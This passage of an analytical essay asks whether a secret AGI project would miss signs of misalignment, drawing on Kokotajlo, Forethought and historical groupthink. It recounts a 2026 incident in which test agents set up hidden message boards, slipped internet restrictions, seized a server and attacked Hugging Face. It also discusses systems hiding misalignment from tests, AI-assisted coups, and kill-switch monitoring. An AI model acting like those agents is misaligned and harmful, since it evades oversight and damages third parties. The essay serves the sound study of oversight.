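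Some successes stayed hidden for decades. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German military messages during the Second World War, but the public did not learn of this until the 1970s. A list of secret groups compiled in 1970 would have missed one of the most successful.

The bias can also work the other way, because secrecy hides failures that do no visible harm. The authorities did not notice when Aum sprayed its useless toxin in 1990. If Aum's members had not been arrested after the subway attack, researchers might never have studied their earlier mistakes. So we can't assume that secret groups are better than their reputation. We can use the famous cases to study how screening and secrecy cause errors, but not to estimate how often they do.

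### A comparison that would isolate screening

Historical cases cover only some of the combinations needed for a good comparison. Saddam's circle and Aum were screened for loyalty, but their members also feared for their lives and often lacked the skills they needed. Los Alamos and Kennedy's missile crisis group kept secrets but did not choose members for personal loyalty. The cases do not include a screened group of highly skilled people who can disagree without being punished, which is what a well-run covert AI project might try to be.

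In *The Costs of Patronage* (2018), Guo Xu isolated the effect of favouritism, though not of loyalty screening, by studying the governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Because the ministers in charge changed, he could compare the same governor's record with and without social ties to the minister. When ministers could appoint whomever they liked, governors with such ties got better-paid posts, raised less revenue and invested less. These differences disappeared after Britain abolished patronage appointments. The study suggests that favouritism can lower performance even where nobody fears execution. But social ties to a minister are not the same as devotion to him, and the results on revenue and investment don't show whether favoured governors were less willing to report dangers.

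A similar study of warnings would need an organisation that stopped choosing people for loyalty in some offices but not others, at a time its leaders did not pick. Researchers could then compare written forecasts from both kinds of office, before and after the change, with what happened. They would count false alarms as well as missed dangers, and record each official's qualifications to check whether any improvement came from greater skill or greater frankness. To measure secrecy separately, they would look for offices that outside reviewers had begun to inspect while the staff stayed the same.

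If loyalists' forecasts were badly wrong 35 per cent of the time and other officials' 20 per cent, a study would need about 140 independent forecasts from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Access would be a bigger obstacle than sample size, since a leader who screens for loyalty is unlikely to let researchers read the files.

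## Would a covert AI project miss signs of misalignment? The arguments

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group, predicted that a company building very powerful AI in secret would probably end up trusting a system it shouldn't. He made the argument in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thought there was a good chance somebody would train one before the end of the decade.

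### A few dozen checkers and a small circle of judges

Kokotajlo guessed that AI companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before they announced it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and attempts to shut them down. AGI would also be easier to hide than earlier secret projects, since AI systems would do much of the research and fewer employees would need to know.

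Secrecy limits who can look for faults. If only a few teams, the leaders and the security staff know what the newest systems can do, a few dozen people would have to find out whether those systems are aligned. They would report to a similarly small circle of company leaders and selected US executive branch officials, who would decide which worries to take seriously and which remedies are worth their drawbacks.

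Kokotajlo imagines, for instance, a proposal to retrain a system so that people could monitor its high-level thoughts. The objections would each sound sensible. Retraining would take a lot of time and money and make the system less powerful, nobody would be sure it would work, and the system probably wouldn't be thinking anything terrible anyway.

The circle would also hear from few outsiders. Kokotajlo expected the company to confide in the President early, because the President might then regard an employee who raised the alarm as a traitor. He couldn't judge the safety evidence himself, and he would hesitate to call in many experts because any of them might leak.

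Finally, the people in charge would want to believe that they hadn't taken huge risks and that the methods they had approved were sound. Kokotajlo concludes that the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge think is aligned.

Wishful thinking is only one of his explanations for this. He also thinks the system might pretend to be aligned, which could fool even people who were honest with themselves. So the argument can hold without groupthink, because a few dozen frank and careful people might still fail to find a well-hidden fault.

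### How much of this is forecast

Most of these claims are predictions, and Kokotajlo said he wasn't confident in them. He draws mainly on the Manhattan Project and the state of AI science. The Manhattan Project tried to stay hidden from Congress, and its physicists judged among themselves whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. On the science, he points out that SpaceX's engineers have detailed simulations and well-understood physics, yet their Starship rocket had kept blowing up. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will acquire in training. The lack of such laws is a good reason to expect faults, but it applies to open projects as much as to secret ones.

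He cites no research on groups for the claim about wishful thinking. Turner and colleagues' experiments on threatened groups give the claim some support, since leaders who had approved a safety method would also have a reputation to protect. But the participants were students working for less than an hour, and the experiments don't show how strongly the wish to protect a reputation would affect people who might die if they were wrong.

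In a footnote, Kokotajlo also put odds on several kinds of misalignment. The odds add up to 95 per cent, and their labels don't match his list, so they aren't a usable estimate of the risk.

### What Forethought argues

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is mainly about small groups that deliberately use AI to seize power. Its authors, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, worry that executives or officials could do this, for example by secretly training systems to obey them. They think it could happen whether or not the AI is aligned. If the AI were misaligned and good at hiding it, the plotters might stage a successful coup and then lose power to the AI. If it were obviously misaligned, they would be less likely to use it.

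The authors share Kokotajlo's belief in outside checks, but they do not claim that members of a small group talk one another out of their doubts. They want companies to tell more people what their systems can do, so that more people can notice risks and intervene. They also prefer independent auditors, because a company that audits itself has a conflict of interest.

In Forethought's earlier *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar argued that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice, but that it would not have to race a Western competitor. They thought it very unclear whether one project or several would be better, and tentatively preferred several because of the danger of concentrating power. They made no claim about groupthink in this paper either.

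A single project could also be large and open, with thousands of workers and oversight from Congress, while one of several competing companies could hide its best system from nearly all its staff. The point about outside experts still matters for a covert project, because people who can expose deliberate abuse could presumably also spot an honest mistake. This is an inference from Forethought's work, not a claim Forethought makes.

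### Why misalignment is harder to see than a damaged O-ring

In most of the earlier cases, people could find evidence of the danger if they looked. The swamp at the Bay of Pigs was on the map, and NASA's engineers could examine the scorched O-rings after each flight. A misaligned AI system, however, might behave well because people were watching it, which would hide the danger.

Kokotajlo therefore distinguishes between ordinary faults and faults that lead a system to prevent people from noticing them. Developers can find ordinary faults by trial and error, but a single concealed fault could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its developers and they have given it wide access and responsibility.

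A clean test result is less reassuring if a misaligned system can hide its misalignment. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its system is misaligned, and an aligned system would pass a certain test 99 per cent of the time. If a misaligned system would pass only 30 per cent of the time, a pass should lower the team's estimate to about 7 per cent. If a misaligned system could recognise the test and pass it 95 per cent of the time, a pass should lower the estimate only to about 19 per cent. A team that felt much safer after a pass in the second case would be mistaken, even if everybody in it spoke freely.

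A team can also be too suspicious, as happened with the Iraq weapons estimate. If it treated every passed test as a trick, it would never use any system.

Some kinds of misalignment would show no signs during testing. Kokotajlo gives the example of a system whose good behaviour depends on a false belief. It might pass every test without deceiving anyone, and its behaviour might change only when it learned the truth. Other systems might pursue exactly the goals their creators intended, with disastrous effects that nobody had foreseen.

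Developers might also lack the quick feedback that helped Aum's chemists. They may not find out how a system uses real power until it has that power, and by then it could do serious harm.

All this makes misalignment hard for anyone to detect. It is a particular problem for a covert project only if outsiders would notice things or try tests that insiders would not.

### How much the number of people matters

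An illustration with invented numbers shows what a project might lose by keeping its staff small. Suppose a system gives one sign of misalignment. Each of n people has a chance p of noticing it, independently of the others, and anyone who notices it reports it with chance s. The chance that any one person makes a report is ps, so the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − ps)^n

Suppose each person has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a sign of misalignment and, having noticed it, a 50 per cent chance of reporting it. A group of 200 will produce at least one report about 99 per cent of the time, and a group of 12 about 26 per cent of the time. If fear or loyalty lowers the chance of reporting to 10 per cent in the smaller group, its figure falls to 6 per cent.

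The number of people matters more than their frankness here. Twelve people who reported everything they noticed would produce a report only 46 per cent of the time, while 200 people who reported a tenth of what they noticed would do so 63 per cent of the time. Kokotajlo's few dozen would do better than the twelve even if they reported only half of what they noticed, since 36 such people would produce a report 60 per cent of the time.

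The leader of the large group would also hear from about five people on average, who would be harder to dismiss as cranks than one person would. The group of twelve would produce an average of 0.3 reports, so any warning would usually come from one person.

But people in the same field often share assumptions. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that they all have the same blind spot, perhaps because they all trust a test that the system can recognise. This halves each figure, and hiring more people of the same kind cannot raise the chance of a report above 50 per cent.

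A reliable automatic monitor could make up for most of this. The last column below assumes a monitor that doesn't share the blind spot, catches the sign 90 per cent of the time and alerts the people in charge directly.

| | No shared blind spot | 50% chance of a shared blind spot | The same, with a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people who report half of what they notice | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| 12 people who report half | 26% | 13% | 91% |
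| 12 people who report a tenth | 6% | 3% | 90% |

With such a monitor, the covert project would be almost as likely to get a warning as the open one. But the monitor's designers might have the same blind spot as everyone else, in which case the figures in the last column would fall to between 45 and 50 per cent. Who receives the alert also matters. If the monitor alerted one of the twelve reluctant people in the bottom row, and that person passed on only a tenth of such alerts, the leader would have about a 12 per cent chance of receiving a report.

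Large groups also raise more false alarms. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting an aligned system as misaligned, a group of 200 would produce at least one false report 87 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for a group of twelve. A leader of the larger group who stopped work after every report would rarely finish a project. He would instead have to consider how many people were worried and how good their evidence was, and he might judge badly.

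### Could a few people with good tests be enough?

A small team could match a large one if its members were much better at noticing signs of misalignment. In the example, twelve people who reported half of what they noticed would do as well as the 200 if each had a 69 per cent chance of noticing the sign. Good instruments can make that kind of difference.

In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggested that a company might have sophisticated internal tests for scheming, which is when an AI pretends to be aligned while pursuing other aims. The AI might be unable to cheat on these tests if nobody had taught it how to pass them.

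He also gave a reason to keep teams apart. If the people who train a system can see the test code, they can teach the system to pass. Dividing the work can therefore protect a test, even though it also creates hidden profiles.

However, Davidson was describing tests that a company might have, and other researchers doubt that they exist. Kokotajlo wrote in 2025 that developers couldn't measure a system's goals after training because the methods for interpreting its inner workings were still at an early stage. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that models may recognise when people are testing them, underperform on purpose and conceal their aims.

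Bad tests would handicap an open project as well. So the disagreement is partly about whether the result depends on the tests, however many people run them, or whether extra researchers may find misalignment that others missed, as extra readers may find errors in a long computer program. Kokotajlo's proposals make most sense if extra researchers help. He wants companies to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, and to publish their reasons for thinking the models safe. He estimates that his proposals would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

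Kokotajlo is probably right that more people with different ideas would find more signs of misalignment, until there is a test that reliably reveals an AI's hidden aims. A dozen careful people could do most of the checking with such a test. Kokotajlo admits that under his proposals the same small, biased group would still make the decisions, though it would hear from a wider range of people first.

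### Plotters who need a loyal AI

People who plan to seize power with an AI have a strong reason to check that it is loyal to them. When Daniel Filan interviewed Davidson, he argued that if a company can train an AI to hide its loyalty to the company from everyone else, the company should worry that the AI is also hiding its true aims from the company. A leader who was 95 per cent sure of his AI's loyalty would still be taking a 1 in 20 chance of handing power to it. That risk makes sense only if he thinks losing control would be less than 19 times as bad as success would be good, and the heads of AI companies already have comfortable lives to lose.

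Davidson was not convinced, because a company that had decided to use its AI widely would already have accepted some risk of misalignment, and training the AI to be secretly loyal might not add much to that risk. He conceded that plotters would probably want to spread their AI faster than they otherwise would, so a real fear of misalignment would hold them back.

Someone can also have a reason to test an AI without being able to. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the chief executive lacks the technical skill to make his company's AI secretly loyal to him, and he doesn't dare ask his engineers to do something close to treason, so he has the AI do it instead. He badly needs to know whether he can trust the AI, but he can't safely ask the people who could check.

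The story is fiction and assumes that developers have learned how to give AI the goals they intend. Its authors acknowledge that an AI loyal to the chief executive and one only using him would look the same from outside. He might therefore have to be unreasonably confident to go ahead, which they hope would deter people like him.

The risk of misalignment would deter cautious leaders of covert projects more than rash ones. If ten leaders had equally good evidence about their systems, those who went ahead would tend to be those who most underestimated the risk. So even if most leaders would test carefully and give up, the few who acted could be badly mistaken.

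Leaders who only wanted to keep secrets from competitors would be in a better position, because they could ask their own engineers to run the tests. They would also suffer if the AI turned on them, but a shared danger doesn't always make people look harder for bad news, and in Bénabou's model it can make them look less hard.

### Stopping quickly and competing openly

A small group can stop work faster than a large one because fewer people have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse sees a related advantage in a single AI project run by the US government. Such a project could set limits beyond which work must stop, without its leaders worrying that a less careful American company would overtake them.

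Under her proposal, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through one designated contact, although longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Toyota gives its assembly-line workers a similar power to stop production. The contact would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

These rules would help only if leaders respected them. Hastings-Woodhouse expects incentives inside such a project to favour people who make less cautious assessments. If tests were inconclusive, leaders might also accept some risk of catastrophe because they feared an adversary would get ahead. She therefore wants Congress to set up a board of technical experts with the power to block the next stage of work. A covert project would have no such board unless it told more people about itself.

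Secrecy can also make a project harder to stop. Kennedy worried about what disappointed exiles would say if he cancelled the Bay of Pigs invasion. Similarly, the leaders of a covert AI project might continue because they couldn't explain a sudden halt to investors or officials without revealing what had gone wrong.

The remaining objection to openness is that if a company announced how capable its systems were, its rivals might work faster and spend less time on safety. Published results could also show them which lines of research were worth pursuing. Kokotajlo accepted this argument until he came to think that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would learn of a secret American project anyway. He notes that the Soviet Union knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

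His reply works better for China than for other American companies, which are unlikely to spy as well as the Soviet Union did. Competition might also do some good. Davidson and Hadshar point out that rival companies have reason to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research to look responsible. They don't know whether this would outweigh the pressure to cut corners. Kokotajlo would let the public see what the systems can do and let scientists study them, but he doesn't want companies to publish everything, and he would keep the models themselves away from terrorists.

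In the earlier example, only severe haste would cancel the advantage of having more people. If working in a hurry halved each person's chance of noticing the sign, 200 people would still produce a report 92 per cent of the time, as long as they had no shared blind spot. But haste could also make leaders less willing to believe a report or to stop work because of it, and adding more people would do little about that.

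## How warnings were handled inside AI companies in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task on a computer by itself, one action at a time. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of misalignment about six weeks earlier.

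The OpenAI incident shows how warnings about a misaligned system can fail in a company without loyalty screening. OpenAI was not a covert project, and nothing published about the incident suggests that it chose its staff for loyalty, so the case can't show what such screening does.

### From the first sighting to the break-in

Some of the agents' training tasks in May were impossible because the agents couldn't reach the files they needed. On 12 May one agent left a note on an internal server asking other agents to upload a missing file. The server was only supposed to supply software packages, but other agents found the note and added their own, turning the server into an unauthorised message board. By 26 May agents had also used it to reach the internet. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report of 26 August that, around 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent using the board and instances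 of forbidden internet access.

In late June, agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test the models' full abilities. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test and found that agents were using a server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

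On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had found. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Within about a day the agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own commands on 41 production servers and copied private data. According to METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

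Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that had got deep into the company's systems. A day later the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that it had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation.

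The warnings got this far:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | How far the warning got |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Noticed, but not reported to the leaders who handled the July response, or not in a way that made its importance clear |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to agents using the board and moving through the network | Noticed and reported to on-call staff, who either did not believe it was serious or chose not to act |
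| 5 July | Responders found that agents had administrator control of the server | Noticed, reported and believed, but staff acted only on the server's flaws |
| 19–20 July | Responders found agents inside OpenAI's systems and linked them to Hugging Face | Passed all four steps, after the harm |

### What the leaders did not know on 5 July

OpenAI states that on 5 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. They treated the episode as a break-in through faulty software, and their repairs were sensible for that danger. But the agents habitually looked for ways out and told one another about them, and closing one route did not change that.

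Invented numbers can illustrate how much the earlier sightings might have changed the leaders' minds. Suppose the leaders thought there was a 10 per cent chance that agents had this habit and a 90 per cent chance that a single run had stumbled on a flaw. If a compromised server was twice as likely when agents had the habit, finding one should have raised their estimate that agents had it to 18 per cent. Suppose the leaders had also known that agents in separate training runs had been leaving each other notes since May, and that this was ten times as likely if agents had the habit. Their estimate should then have risen to 69 per cent, and resuming the tests two days later would have looked much riskier.

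The facts were spread among different teams, much as in a hidden profile, but the responders of 27 June had already connected several of them. They knew about the message board, the test and the movement through the network, and on-call staff still let the run continue.

That advice may have been less careless than it looks now. A test of hacking ability naturally sets off hacking alarms, and staff could easily have assumed that the agents were just doing what the test asked. OpenAI also describes cheating on tasks as a long-standing problem in all current leading models, mostly through simple shortcuts such as finding answers on public websites. Staff may have grown used to it, a process known as the normalisation of deviance.

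An episode on a dormant German wiki for software developers suggests that OpenAI was also unsure who should handle this problem. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents began writing there on 24 May and left roughly 17,000 posts, many of which passed answers between agents. Somebody on OpenAI's office network started browsing the site on 21 June, and the agents stopped editing the next day. Apparently someone at OpenAI had noticed the problem and acted on it five days before the 27 June alert reached people who decided to let a similar problem continue.

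OpenAI did not disclose the wiki episode until outside researchers published it in September. It then said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", whereas the Hugging Face break-in went through its security process. A security team checks for intruders and a research team studies what a model has learned, so both could easily see agents passing notes to one another as minor.

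The remedies OpenAI announced in August fit this reading. It planned to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who has the right to pause a run. Companies often promise clearer rules after an accident, whatever caused it, so this is only moderate evidence that the old rules were unclear.

### Employees who did speak up

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (29 September 2026, also carried by DT Next) reports that two employees emailed executives months before the break-in to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The unnamed workers said that no new protections followed. Two employees, also unnamed, said that colleagues had raised similar concerns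 for months and that the company had dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took every security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said it was still improving its practices but recognised "a need to move faster".

The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, which is good evidence that the employees gave the warnings, but we have only the workers' word for what happened afterwards. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, and readers can't tell how many other employee warnings turned out to be unfounded. But OpenAI's own report supports the two employees on their main point. Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring of chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts) focused on staff who used models for coding rather than on research runs. OpenAI calculates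 that its present monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably slightly optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor after learning what to look for.

These warnings passed the first two steps, as the Challenger engineers' warning did. It is harder to say whether the executives disbelieved them, since talking about release dates doesn't mean denying the danger. The executives may have accepted that monitoring was thin and thought the delay would be worse.

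Warnings from outsiders also met resistance at first. In July researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Hacktron's researchers had no jobs or friendships at OpenAI to protect, so the trouble in both cases seems to have been with the people who received the warnings.

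### Closeness, fear or haste

None of this looks much like groupthink in Janis's sense, which requires a close decision-making group whose members gave up their doubts to preserve its unity. The published accounts don't describe how well OpenAI's leaders knew one another or what they said when they resumed testing. The accounts do show that the leaders lacked facts that people below them had, which would have handicapped even a group of strangers.

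The incentive view explains more, though whatever risk there was in speaking did not silence the employees who wrote to executives. The view fits the executives better, because they had reason to want the models released on time. It might also explain why the late May sighting went no further, if members of that team feared looking like alarmists, but OpenAI has not published what they thought or whom they told.

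Haste and unclear responsibility are enough to explain what outsiders can see. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after it found that agents had taken over a server, and different teams seem to have classified much the same behaviour differently. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, told the Times that the incident was in some sense specific to OpenAI, which he thought had very bad security and sloppy training practices. He added that other companies were not much better. If he is right about OpenAI, a better-run company might have caught the problem even if its staff had treated one another the same way.

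If ordinary companies miss warnings this badly, a similar failure in a covert project would not be good evidence that loyalty was the cause. But a covert project could suffer from haste and confusion as much as OpenAI did, so even an unusually frank one could fail in the same way.

The agents were also not hard to catch. OpenAI found that they openly described their attempts to deceive in their chains of thought, and it found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers rather than the automatic graders. Its later reviews showed that agents had probed their surroundings more and more during a training run. The evidence was in OpenAI's records, but nobody looked for it in time. Agents that hid their aims from people would be harder to catch.

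### Warnings that stopped a model

OpenAI heeded some internal warnings in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks. The staff saw failures that the company's tests had not caught, including unwanted actions, and OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then let a limited number of people use the model again.

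OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so the pause must have come earlier, and fear of a public scandal over the attack can't explain it. OpenAI was therefore able to act on one warning while failing to act on others. Perhaps it helped that staff were using the model themselves and saw what it did, whereas few people were watching the ExploitGym runs.

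In August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had decided in advance what level of ability would call for extra caution, and doubt about whether Astra had reached it was enough to delay the release. On 27 June, by contrast, doubt had been a reason to let the run continue. The Hugging Face incident also led OpenAI to pause much of its model development for two weeks, Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

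The clearest case of an employee warning that worked came on 28 September, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had voiced security concerns (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

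By then OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny, and technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The researchers might have had less success in a quieter year, or on a project unknown to outsiders. Companies also have good reason to announce the warnings they heed, while the ones they ignore tend to come out through leaks. We therefore can't tell from the known cases whether companies heed warnings more often than they ignore them.

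It may be easier to heed a warning before a release than during a run. A release needs somebody's approval, so people can raise doubts while leaders are already making a decision. Once a test is running, somebody has to interrupt it, which can be difficult even with a good alarm. In September, an agent in training got around an internet filter to consult an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised the alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as planned, staff were confused about whether to stop it, and it continued for two and a half hours until somebody ended it by hand.

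In its August report, OpenAI had said it expected responders to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. The new rule rightly put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue, but evidently not everyone was ready to apply it. OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

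In November OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room, which can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that it is safe to run. This should help with the mechanical part of September's delay, but it does less for the part caused by people being unsure whether to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published how often it uses the system or how many of the stops were false alarms.

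### What staff were saying in November

By late November the disagreement had widened from particular tests to whether companies should release their best models at all. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 24 November, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit before safety.

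An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when this was costly. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed a recent model's initial training to improve security. The delay may be another case of a company heeding a warning, but the article doesn't say who raised the concern.

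Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they are a small share of the staff at two large companies. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article is better evidence that serious dissent exists than that most employees share it. Not all senior people were silent, either. Anthropic's head of alignment had written publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. But executives who publicly agree with such warnings can still seem out of touch to employees who see no change in what the company does.

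These employees could at least argue with their colleagues and, when that failed, talk to the press. After the article appeared, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. But one proposal under debate was to keep the most advanced models for internal use only. A company that did this and also stopped describing those models would become more like a covert project, even if nobody had planned it.

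### Who found out, and how much they could see

OpenAI's own alert on 19 July uncovered the agents, but outsiders did much to establish what had happened. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* recounts that Hugging Face had already publicly described an attack by a swarm of autonomous agents, without knowing whose model was behind it. Hugging Face's records then helped OpenAI confirm the connection. Independent researchers exposed the wiki episode, and reporters revealed that employees had emailed executives about monitoring.

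A victim of a covert project might still investigate the attack and make it public. But getting an answer would be much harder, because the project could stay silent or deny involvement, and few people would know whom to ask. Reporters would have fewer sources, and those sources would risk more by talking.

Even OpenAI gave outsiders only a partial view. It asked METR and Redwood to examine events from 7 to 13 July and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. That period excludes the sighting in May, the advice of 27 June and the discovery of 5 July. The independent investigators could therefore explain a good deal about the agents but very little about how staff had handled the warnings. The public depends on OpenAI's own account and anonymous employees for that information.

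Investigators with legal powers could get further. By late August the attorney general of Alabama had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The most useful documents would be the messages of the team that saw the board in May, the on-call log for 27 June and any notes on the decision to resume testing. Each explanation predicts something different about them:

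| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Closeness | People had doubts early on and sincerely gave them up after talking to colleagues, with no penalty in prospect |
| Fear of penalties | People kept their doubts but shared them only in private, and earlier critics had lost pay, promotion or access |
| Habit | Staff had closed many similar alerts as harmless and tolerated worse behaviour as time passed |
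| Haste | Staff wanted more time to investigate, and leaders refused because of a release date |
| Unclear responsibility | Each team thought another was dealing with the matter, or nobody knew who could stop a run |

The investigators would also need to know how many similar warnings came to nothing, a number OpenAI has not published. The on-call staff's advice on 27 June was an understandable mistake if they had handled 300 similar alerts that year and all the others were harmless, but it was reckless if they had handled five and two were serious.

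## When most of the team are AI systems

If AI systems did much of the research in a covert project, as Kokotajlo expected, the leader could also have them review each other's work and advise him. They might supply the dissent that a small human group lacks, since they have no careers to protect. But models tend to agree with their users, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The reviewing system might even have the fault it is supposed to find.

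### Teams that did worse than a single agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one AI agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. The single agent and the team each had to build a program with a safety goal and a business goal that could not both be met.

In one task, the program decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget was enough to treat only 14. In the other task, the program recommended news articles, and the most popular ones were mostly misinformation.

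In each team, a project manager divided the job into eight parts and gave each part to a different coder. The coders could not message one another. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, running each arrangement about 30 times per model. They scored safety by the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The teams' average scores fell below the single agent's by this many percentage points:

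| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't safely predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

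The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm once they discovered it. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. When the researchers statistically adjusted for whether agents had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the gap shrank to 4 points.

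This is good evidence, though not proof, that the teams' failure to check their work mattered on the sepsis task. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but could not assign which teams would test their work, and the teams that did may have been more careful in other ways. An AI model judged what the agents had done, and it had access to each program's final score, much as Tetlock's coders knew how their historical cases had ended. The researchers tried to limit hindsight bias by requiring a quotation for every judgement.

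The explanation accounts for much less of the gap on the news task, where the same adjustment reduced it only from 12 points to 10. Teams running on Mythos Preview never discovered the harm on that task, yet they did almost as well as the single agent.

### One agent with responsibility and authority

Two changes made together most reliably restored the single agent's behaviour. The project manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. Before dividing up the work, the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. On the sepsis task, this combination brought the teams back to the single-agent range. On the news task, the teams came within a few points of the single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. Each change alone worked less consistently.

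In the researchers' tests, having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when the reviews concentrated on safety. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. Janis's first remedy, asking every member to be a critical evaluator, is similar, so it may do little for a team of AI agents unless one of them also has the job of checking the team's combined work.

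A third task asked agents to write consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote proposals that were less ethical than a single agent's, and adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's. For most of the other models, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller.

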